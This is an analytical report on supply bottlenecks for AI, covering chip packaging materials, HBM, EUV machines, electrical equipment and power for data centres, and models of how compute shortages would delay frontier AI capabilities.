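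AI chip packages use more of Ajinomoto's packaging film because their substrates are larger and have more layers. Servers and network equipment accounted for 70% of the company's film in the year to March 2026, up from 40% in fiscal 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. AI's share is probably lower, because these figures include ordinary servers. Most of the remaining 30% goes into personal computers and other electronics.

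Ajinomoto makes about 2 million square metres of film a month and plans to raise capacity by about half by 2030. Its next plant isn't due until around 2032. It told customers in May that prices would rise by about 30%. Goldman Sachs expects demand for finished substrates to exceed supply by about 10% in late 2026, 21% in 2027 and 42% in 2028.

Chinese companies are developing alternatives to Ajinomoto's film. Huazheng New Material is reportedly running a plant at its full capacity of 3 million square metres a year and plans to double that capacity at the end of 2026. Ajinomoto's reported 95% market share would leave little more than 1 million square metres a year for all its competitors, so either its share is lower or the Chinese figures include film that can't yet compete with its products. Customers still need to test the new films for the most complex packages, so Ajinomoto remains very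 hard to replace.

Substrates also contain fine glass cloth, which stiffens them. Silicon expands very little when heated, so a substrate that expanded much more would warp and could break the connections to the chip. The Japanese company Nittobo makes the leading low-expansion cloth, called T-Glass. *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡* (2026), in the magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that supply has been tight for nearly three years and that Nvidia has approached Nittobo directly, even though several other companies are between them in the supply chain.

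Nittobo plans to invest another 20 billion yen (about $127 million) and raise its T-Glass capacity to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). The investment is only about 0.2% of TSMC's 2026 budget, so money is not the main obstacle. A new supplier has to develop a special glass, draw it into fibre, weave it into extremely thin cloth and pass customers' tests (DIGITIMES, 2026, *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局*). Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are trying to become alternative suppliers. In June, the industry expected the shortage to last through 2027 (Wang, 2026, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*).

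No reliable figure exists for the share of low-expansion cloth used for AI. Ordinary processors also need substrates, which are already in short supply. Intel told US regulators that a substrate shortage had kept it from meeting all demand for its data-centre processors in the third quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is expanding its substrate production with financial help from customers, but its new lines won't start until September 2028 in South Korea and June 2030 in Vietnam. A limit on film or cloth would greatly restrict AI, but it would also restrict ordinary servers and computers.

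### Why EUV machines are different

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it delivers only a few dozen a year. Stopping those deliveries to limit AI would not reduce existing production, though, because each machine works for many years.

Suppose chipmakers have 300 EUV machines and normally add 50 a year. If deliveries stop for a year, they finish the year with 300 machines instead of 350, or 14% fewer. Now suppose AI chips would have used 40% of the 350 machines, or 140. If AI companies outbid everyone else, they still get the use of 140, while makers of phones, computers and other products get 160 instead of 210, or 24% fewer.

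Chipmakers can also get more from the machines they have. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and moving some work between fabs. It doesn't plan to use High-NA EUV, ASML's newer and more precise machines, until 2030. Withholding only those machines would therefore have little effect on TSMC's production of AI chips before then.

A long halt in EUV deliveries would matter much more, because new fabs could not print their most advanced layers. But ASML announced in July that it would expand EUV production for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's earnings call.

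### Which limits would affect AI first?

The table applies the earlier rule for a market in which AI companies outbid everyone else. The delays are rough estimates and don't account for inventories. For HBM and packaging, the delay is based on Epoch AI's figure of eight weeks between packaging and sale. For wafers, the delay is the three months a wafer spends in the fab plus about ten weeks from finished wafer to sale.

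| Input | AI share of use | Supply cut that would halve AI use | Delay before AI chip deliveries fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 90% in 2025 | 55% | Two months |
| CoWoS packaging | About 87% in 2025 | 57% | Two months |
| 3-nanometre wafers | Just under 60% in 2026 | About 70% | Five months |
| 3-nanometre wafers, forecast | 86% in 2027 | 57% | Five months |
| Build-up film | Probably below 70% | Probably over 65% | Probably a few months |
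| Low-expansion glass cloth | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a few months |
| New EUV machines | Unknown | Depends on how long the halt lasts | A year or more |

HBM and packaging are the best candidates for a quick and selective limit. Stocks of HBM also seem small. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials at the end of January 2026. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was HBM, which would last about three weeks at Nvidia's average rate of use in 2025. Unsold finished chips would extend the supply somewhat.

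Limiting HBM could even help phone and computer makers. Estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of memory bits demanded in 2026 but takes more than a fifth of memory wafer area. If memory makers halved HBM output and switched the freed lines to ordinary memory, they could produce roughly 15% more ordinary memory. Limiting memory wafers would hurt phone and computer makers, because AI companies could outbid them for the remaining supply and memory makers could devote more of it to HBM.

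A packaging limit would be easier to get around if it covered only TSMC. Packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor can do some of the same work, and Intel has a rival method called EMIB-T, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate. Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's capacity to match 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid. That would replace only about a sixth of the capacity TSMC plans to have by then. HBM comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a limit on it would need to cover fewer companies. Designers could still build AI chips with ordinary memory, but those chips would move data more slowly and be less suited to frontier training.

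## Can shortages of electrical equipment, metals and water hold back data centres?

AI chips need data centres that can power and cool them. A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, while large transformers take two to three years to arrive and big gas turbines take about five. These waits have delayed American projects, but AI companies have found ways round many of them, and capacity has kept growing fast.

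### What a one-gigawatt site needs

One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much power as 313,000 typical American homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026).

The electricity passes through several transformers on its way to the chips. One at the power plant raises the voltage for long-distance lines, and others lower it at the site. Several hundred smaller units beside the buildings lower it further. At each stage, a one-gigawatt site needs about 1.1 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformer capacity, plus spares. It also needs switchgear, the large switches and circuit breakers that direct the current and cut off faulty sections.

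A data centre without a grid connection needs its own power plant, usually gas-fired. Gas turbines are available only 85% to 95% of the time, but data centres aim for at least 99.999%, which allows no more than about five minutes of interruption a year. A data centre therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to supply 1 GW reliably, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026).

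Batteries smooth an AI data centre's power demand, which can swing by more than half of the centre's rated capacity within a second. Spencer and Singh expect data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

A Microsoft data centre in Chicago used about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, according to the US copper industry. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need about 27,000 tonnes, though AI sites may need more or less.

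Water use depends on the cooling system. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a one-gigawatt site that ran at full power all year and removed all its heat this way would evaporate about 13 million cubic metres. Closed systems that cool with outside air use very little water but more electricity.

| Input | For a one-gigawatt site | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
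| Large transformers | About 1.1 GVA at the site and 1.1 GVA at the power plant | New factory capacity expected in 2026: nearly 200 GVA |
| Gas turbines, if off the grid | 1.3–1.7 GW | Planned 2026 output of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy: about 42 GW |
| Copper | About 27,000 tonnes | World mine output: about 23 million tonnes a year |
| Cooling water | From almost none to 13 million cubic metres a year | US public water supply: about 50 billion cubic metres a year |

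The transformer comparison uses Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, and the turbine figures come from Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025).

Metals and water are unlikely to limit data centres nationally. Water can still stop a project in a dry area, where the site would compete with households and farms for supply. Optical fibre is harder to assess, because the amount a site needs depends on how its network connects the chips.

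### Why transformers and turbines take years to arrive

| Equipment | Wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 2–3 years on average, up to 5 | Up about 77% since 2019 |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years | About $1,450 per kilowatt |
| Small gas turbine | 18–24 months | Up to $2,500 per kilowatt |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | Depends on the site |

Estimates of transformer waits vary widely. Rystad Energy puts them at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found an average wait of 128 weeks in mid-2025, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. The five-year figure comes from the research firm Sightline Climate and describes the worst cases. The trend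 is clearer, with average waits rising from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*.

Demand for transformers has grown much faster than the industry expected. US orders for power-plant transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, and those for substation transformers rose 116%, according to pv magazine (2026). Data centres account for only part of this growth, because solar and wind farms also need transformers and utilities are replacing old ones.

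People often blame transformer shortages on a shortage of electrical steel, which is used for the core. The current in a transformer reverses the core's magnetism 100 or 120 times a second, which wastes energy as heat. Steelmakers reduce this loss by lining up the crystals in the metal to make grain-oriented electrical steel. Few mills can make it, and Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer.

Factory space and skilled workers seem scarcer than steel for making transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* reports that grain-oriented steel had become 60% to 70% cheaper while transformers stayed expensive. Makers' profit margins on power transformers have roughly quadrupled, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. If steel were the main limit on production, steelmakers should have been able to capture more of that profit. Makers design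 each large transformer for its site, and Spencer and Singh report a severe shortage of people trained to build them.

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. Their customers ordered 70% more in 2025 than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Turbine makers coat their hottest parts with compounds containing yttrium, so China's export controls on yttrium could lengthen the wait for turbines.

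Manufacturers plan to increase supply. GE Vernova aims to raise its output from 20 GW in 2026 to 24 GW in 2028, and Siemens Energy from 22 GW to over 30 GW. Transformer makers have announced nearly $1.8 billion of new factories in North America, according to Power Magazine.

### How many projects have these shortages delayed?

Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the AI data centres due to open in the United States in 2026 would be late or cancelled, mainly because developers couldn't get electrical equipment or enough power. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* reports that developers planned to open at least 16 GW that year, but only about 5 GW was under construction. In 2025, developers delayed 26% of announced capacity and moved back the start of operations for another 10%.

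Those percentages probably overstate the loss of AI capacity, because developers announce far more projects than they can build, and cancelling a site that never had a customer doesn't reduce the world's compute. By January 2026, large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW of demand to the state's grid, where the record peak is 85 GW.

Equipment shortages may also be a smaller cause of delays and cancellations than Sightline suggests. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and directly linked 76 of them to local opposition (Mills, 2026, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*). Some opponents have called for moratoria on data-centre construction. The causes overlap, though, since many residents oppose projects because they expect higher electricity bills.

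The clearest cases are finished buildings without power. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Digital Realty and Stack Infrastructure each had an empty data centre in Santa Clara, California, because the city's utility couldn't supply them. The utility expected to finish upgrading its grid in 2028. The developers were waiting for upgrades to the whole local network, so finding one more transformer wouldn't have shortened the delay.

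### Ways round the queue

On-site gas power is the most popular way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Elon Musk's xAI ran its Tennessee data centre on more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025, and reduced their use once it was connected. It also bought a gas plant abroad and took it apart for shipping.

Spencer and Singh estimate that electricity from such plants costs $180 to $220 a megawatt-hour with less reliable turbines, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Electricity for a one-gigawatt site running at 70% of capacity would cost about $860 million more a year at $200 than at $60.

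AI companies can still save money by paying extra for electricity instead of leaving a data centre idle. Epoch AI uses a cost of about $30 billion for a one-gigawatt site, most of which goes on chips. If the equipment stays useful for five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about $6 billion, enough to cover the extra cost of electricity for seven years.

However, on-site power hasn't yet replaced the grid on a large scale. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 50 GW of planned plants and found that 75% of the capacity had not even reached site preparation by February 2026. They expect on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. Developers of these plants also have to wait for turbines. Smaller turbines based on jet engines arrive sooner but can cost over 50% more.

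Companies can get a place in the queue by ordering before they have a customer. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). This works best for large companies that can afford the loss if no customer appears.

Buying abroad has also helped. Zhou's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* reports that US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025. The largest suppliers are Canada, Mexico and South Korea, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*. Batteries are a greater risk, because China has about 99% of the world's capacity to make the type that most grid storage uses.

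Moving the data centre itself to another country is less promising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries. Gulf states offer cheap energy and capital, but the war has made building there riskier.

Data centres could free the most power without new plants by using less electricity when demand peaks. Utilities build their grids for the hottest or coldest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Epoch AI cites a study which found that US grids could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, by using less during peaks. Epoch AI warns that this estimate may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this on such a scale. Google has agreed to make such cuts in Indiana and Tennessee.

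### Does power limit AI?

Many analysts think shortages can hold back data centres. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on American compute. A Goldman Sachs banker called it "probably the forever bottleneck". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough finished sites near power.

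Epoch AI argued the next month that power would add months, not years, to construction times. It pointed out that US electricity supply had stagnated for decades largely because demand had, so slow growth didn't prove that the country couldn't build more. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a frontier data centre, so a company that can afford the chips can pay a large premium for electricity. Epoch AI added up gas, solar and flexible use and concluded that the United States could probably supply the 100 GW that AI might need by 2030.

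This argument is weakest on turbines. Epoch AI counts more than 200 GW of turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy by 2030, but most will go to other buyers or other countries unless AI companies outbid them. A site that runs only on gas also needs more turbine capacity than it uses. Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site generation is always faster than waiting for a grid connection.

Growth since then has nevertheless fitted Epoch AI's view better. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power shortages seem to delay particular sites, while the supply of chips limits total capacity. Memory makers have sold their output years ahead, and TSMC says its packaging capacity limits its customers' growth. If a lack of power were limiting AI worldwide, unused chips would be piling up and customers would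 have less reason to pay for memory in advance.

That could change as chip output grows. Spencer and Singh cite estimates that memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. New memory fabs will raise that limit, and the grid may not expand fast enough to power the extra servers.

Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, argues that the main power problems will come in the 2030s. She projects that American AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and the same growth rate would take them to 500 GW by 2035. Running constantly, they would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the whole country used in 2025. But her starting point looks too low. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 30 GW in late 2025, and most of that was probably in the United States. If American capacity instead grew from 20 GW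 in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, the same growth rate would take it to only 125 GW in 2035. Even so, the grid would have to expand much faster than it has in recent decades.

Compute could still grow without new power. Leading AI chips do about 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, so an operator who replaces three-year-old chips can get two to three times the compute from the same electricity supply.

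### Who waits when data centres buy first?

Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data centre's cost, so AI companies can outbid most other buyers, much as chipmakers do for helium. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the American supplier Hubbell sold over 80% more to data centres in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while its utility sales slowed. Hubbell was also short of parts for electricity meters, so the slowdown doesn't prove that data centres displaced utilities.

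The AI shares below are rough estimates. The transformer figure is based on the IEA's projection that data centres will cause just under 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. The turbine figure covers only on-site plants. Including power plants that serve data centres through the grid would raise it considerably, since AI accounted for 65% of recent orders at Siemens Energy. The copper figure assumes that the world builds about 30 GW of AI data centres a year.

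| Input | Estimated AI share | Who else waits |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Below 10% worldwide, higher in the United States | Utilities, solar and wind farms, factories |
| Building transformers and switchgear | Unknown, rising quickly | Factories, hospitals, apartment blocks, vehicle chargers |
| Gas turbines | Below 10% | Utilities, countries replacing coal plants |
| Copper | 3–4% | Builders, carmakers, utilities |
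| Batteries | Probably below 10% | Utilities, solar farms |
| Cooling water | Far below 1% nationally | Households and farms nearby |
| Optical fibre | Unknown | Telephone and internet companies |

Utilities face the most serious wait. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. More than half of the country's distribution transformers, the smaller units that serve streets and buildings, are over 33 years old and nearing the end of their lives, according to *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026). A utility that can't get replacements has to keep old units running and risk longer power cuts when they fail.

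New houses compete less directly with data centres for transformers, because they usually get power from small single-phase units, while data centres, factories and hospitals use larger three-phase ones. Power Magazine reports that Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of three-phase units to get worse. Home builders still pay more, because both types need the same steel and skilled workers. A common single-phase model cost $2,500 in 2019 and now costs over $4,500.

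AI uses such a small share of transformers and turbines that limiting their supply would be a poor way to slow it, because other buyers would run short first. Limiting grid connections could target data centres specifically, because a utility knows which customers it is connecting and could serve data centres last. Developers would then have a stronger reason to build their own power plants, so the limit would have to cover those too.

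## How much would slower hardware growth delay frontier models?

If AI companies received 30% fewer chips for a year, the world's compute would fall two to three months behind schedule. The most capable models might lose less time, because leading developers can outbid smaller ones and reassign chips that serve their own customers. Delays of a year or more would require a limit that kept chip production from growing for several years. Such delays would also depend on how much AI systems that do research can make up for missing chips.

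### How far behind the stock would fall

Suppose the world's AI chips provide 100 units of compute at the start of a year and 230 at the end, and no chips retire. The year's shipments must have added 130 units. If a limit on a part such as high-bandwidth memory cuts shipments by 30%, they add only 91:

100 + 0.7 × 130 = 191

The stock ends the year 17% smaller than planned. To turn this into a delay, we need the date on which the stock would have reached 191 without the cut. If it grows by the same percentage every month, that takes

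12 × ln(1.91) ÷ ln(2.3) = 9.3 months

so the world is 2.7 months behind.

The real stock has grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a year's shipments add 230 units to a stock of 100, a 30% cut in shipments leaves 261 units instead of 330, and the delay is 2.4 months. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* gives a 1,000-fold increase between the start of 2022 and mid-2026, or nearly fivefold a year, which makes the delay about two months. The delay changes little because a cut removes more chips when the stock is growing faster, but those chips also take less time to add.

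Over several years, the form of the limit matters more than the growth rate. The table continues the first example, in which the stock normally grows 2.3-fold a year.

| End of year | No limit | Shipments 30% below plan every year | Shipments held at 130 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 191 (2.7 months behind) | 230 (on schedule) |
| 2 | 529 | 400 (4.0 months) | 360 (5.5 months) |
| 3 | 1,217 | 882 (4.6 months) | 490 (13.1 months) |

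A 30% cut in chip shipments never puts the stock of chips more than about five months behind, however long the cut lasts, because shipments still more than double every year. A fixed ceiling on shipments has no effect in the first year, but the delay then keeps growing. Stopping chipmakers from adding capacity would therefore eventually delay AI developers far more than removing a constant share of output.

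### From compute to capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect what AI can do. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert.

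In the model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer finds an algorithm that is twice as efficient, it can get the same result from half the compute. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much research speeds up when developers run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E stops growing, each further improvement takes longer than the last, so developers have to keep increasing E to keep A growing at a steady rate. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

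Combining the two parts gives the main equation:

d log Y/dt = γ × (1 + λ/β) × d log(E + C)/dt

- Y is the 50% time horizon, and d log Y/dt is its growth rate.
- C is training compute, so E + C is all the compute used for research and development.
- γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.
- Inside the brackets, 1 represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better algorithms.

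The equation assumes that developers increase training and experimental compute at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, taking the second value from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much compute eventually raises the time horizon almost eightfold.

If γ and λ/β stay constant, time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. If compute growth then halved, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, time horizons would double every 14 months. Three doublings, enough to go from one-day to eight-day tasks, would take 42 months instead of 21.

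A developer short of chips could still hire more researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers in the model, halving compute growth slows time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The three doublings then take 38 months.

In the model, if a single year's shortage puts compute 2.7 months behind and growth then returns to its old rate, developers eventually reach every milestone about 2.7 months late. A permanent drop in the growth rate delays each milestone more than the one before.

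### Evidence for the model and its forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Each family comes in several sizes trained with much the same algorithms, so the main difference between its members is compute. They plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute for 30 data points. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). Correcting for models whose training data didn't match their size raised this to 95%.

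This supports a stable link between training compute and time horizon fairly well. However, the largest models gained somewhat less than the line predicts, and the Qwen time horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The test also doesn't examine the other half of the model, that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute in their forecasts. These imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In that case, AI would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the historical trend continued. Easier milestones would be delayed less because developers would reach them before the slowdown had lasted long.

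The delays would be longer if larger training runs bring diminishing returns, and there are hints of this in the results for the largest models. In that case, models that can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

### How AI progressed in 2026

So far, time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On the seven-month trend, the best model six months later would have reached a little over four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's current data suggest that time horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023.

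When progress is faster, a slowdown causes a shorter delay. With a doubling time of 129 days, three doublings take 12.7 months, and halving compute growth would stretch that to 25.4 months. The delay would be just over a year, compared with 21 months on the older trend.

METR can't measure the newest models well, and it warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its staff reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

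ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move a milestone's date by about five months at today's pace, or by 17 months if time horizons doubled every 14 months.

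Test results also overstate how much real research AI can do alone. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% time horizon of about three hours for real research, much shorter than the 12 hours METR measured for a model released in February. Even if AI can complete one-month test tasks in 2033, as forecast, it probably won't be able to complete one-month research projects until later.

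### Could better software make up for missing chips?

The model's most doubtful assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. If AI can do the research, better algorithms would make it better at finding further improvements. Progress might then accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, which is called a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, but say that others could reasonably disagree.

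The best evidence against them comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In the simplest version of the model, only faster compute growth could have had this effect. Anthropic may have increased its experimental compute more quickly, but if METR's estimate is right, that explains little of the acceleration.

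The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Scores rose only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from every developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but outsiders can't check this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

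OpenAI's researchers seem to value both chips and AI labour. In separate questions about what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. They would have given up no compute if it were the only thing that mattered. But they would give up a larger share of staff than of compute, which suggests that compute is the scarcer input.

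The model with human researchers can also show what a software-only singularity would require. Let α be the weight of labour in research, which Whitfill and colleagues put at about 0.67, with compute making up the rest. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if

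α × λ/β > 1

The estimates give 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64. Each improvement would therefore help find the next one, but not enough to keep progress from slowing. For progress to accelerate, λ/β would have to exceed about 1.5. The estimates are rough and come from a single company, so they don't rule out a ratio that high.

If the result is below 1, AI researchers would still eventually make time horizons grow almost twice as fast as in the main equation, given the same growth in compute. But halving compute growth would halve the growth rate of time horizons in the long run. Anthropic's recent acceleration is therefore compatible with a future in which the supply of chips still determines the pace of progress.

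AI agents that do research also need chips. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. A chip shortage would force developers to choose between running more agents, testing the agents' ideas and training the next model. If some experiments need a minimum amount of compute, extra agents would eventually have no way to test their ideas. The equation above doesn't include this limit, because in it labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

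### How leading developers could protect themselves

A shortage wouldn't affect every developer equally, though the stock calculation treats the world's chips as one pool. Suppose the leading developers had planned to buy half of the 130 new units in the first example, or 65. If they outbid everyone else for the 91 that arrive, they still get all 65. Everyone else gets 26, which is 60% less than planned.

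Leading developers could also shift chips from serving users to research and training. Suppose a developer planned to have 230 units of compute, half for users and half for research and training, but ends up with 191. It can keep all 115 units for research and training if it cuts the compute for users to 76, about a third less than planned. It would lose revenue that it needs to buy more chips, so it probably couldn't do this for long. The final training run is easier to protect because, by one estimate for OpenAI, it uses only about a tenth of research compute.

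A one-year cut of 30% would therefore probably delay the leaders by less than 2.7 months and smaller developers by more.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less compute. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold difference amounts to almost two years of growth.

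The gap is smaller partly because several American companies share the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from American models and published research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this. The compute model doesn't account for such learning, so it probably overstates how much a follower loses when its own chip supply shrinks. But if a shortage slowed the leaders, followers would have fewer advances to copy.

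Losing access to chips still appears to delay followers. After the United States tightened its rules on renting out AI chips abroad, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed its releases. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of the chip rules and new barriers to copying American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

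### Why a delay at one company matters less

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It moved the start of pretraining, the first major stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

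The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the effect on the world to be much smaller. In its model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities from the pause is two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic keeps its chips and continues its other research, and anything it learns during the six weeks can improve the model it trains in January. Its rivals also keep working. If a company with a one-month lead stops all work for six weeks, its nearest rival reaches the next milestone first, so the milestone is delayed by only one month. The rival may also gain customers, investors and researchers in the meantime, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out.

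Cutting the supply of chips to everyone leaves less compute for experiments as well as training, and rivals can't carry on as planned. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, if the cut put every developer's compute 2.7 months behind, the frontier would eventually be about 2.7 months late. This delay is roughly 30 times the estimated effect of Anthropic's pause, although the two figures come from different models.

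Rules on how companies use their models could delay AI by a similar amount. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that, if this applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delay to AI research automation is close to what a 30% cut in a year's chip shipments would cause, but the waiting period wouldn't reduce anyone's supply of chips.

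## What would such limits cost the economy?

Governments could cause the same short delay in frontier AI with either a broad cut or an AI-only limit. A broad cut reduces the supply of a material that many industries use, such as helium or gallium. An AI-only limit restricts something used mainly for AI chips, such as high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. In a simple illustrative calculation, a broad cut would lose at least eight times as much production per month of delay as an AI-only limit.

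### How a missing material becomes lost output

A chipmaker that lacks one cheap material can't make its chips, and its customers can't finish the cars or radars that need them. The damage can therefore far exceed the price of the material. Economists estimate it with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The tables rest on an equation by the economist Wassily Leontief:

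x = Ax + y

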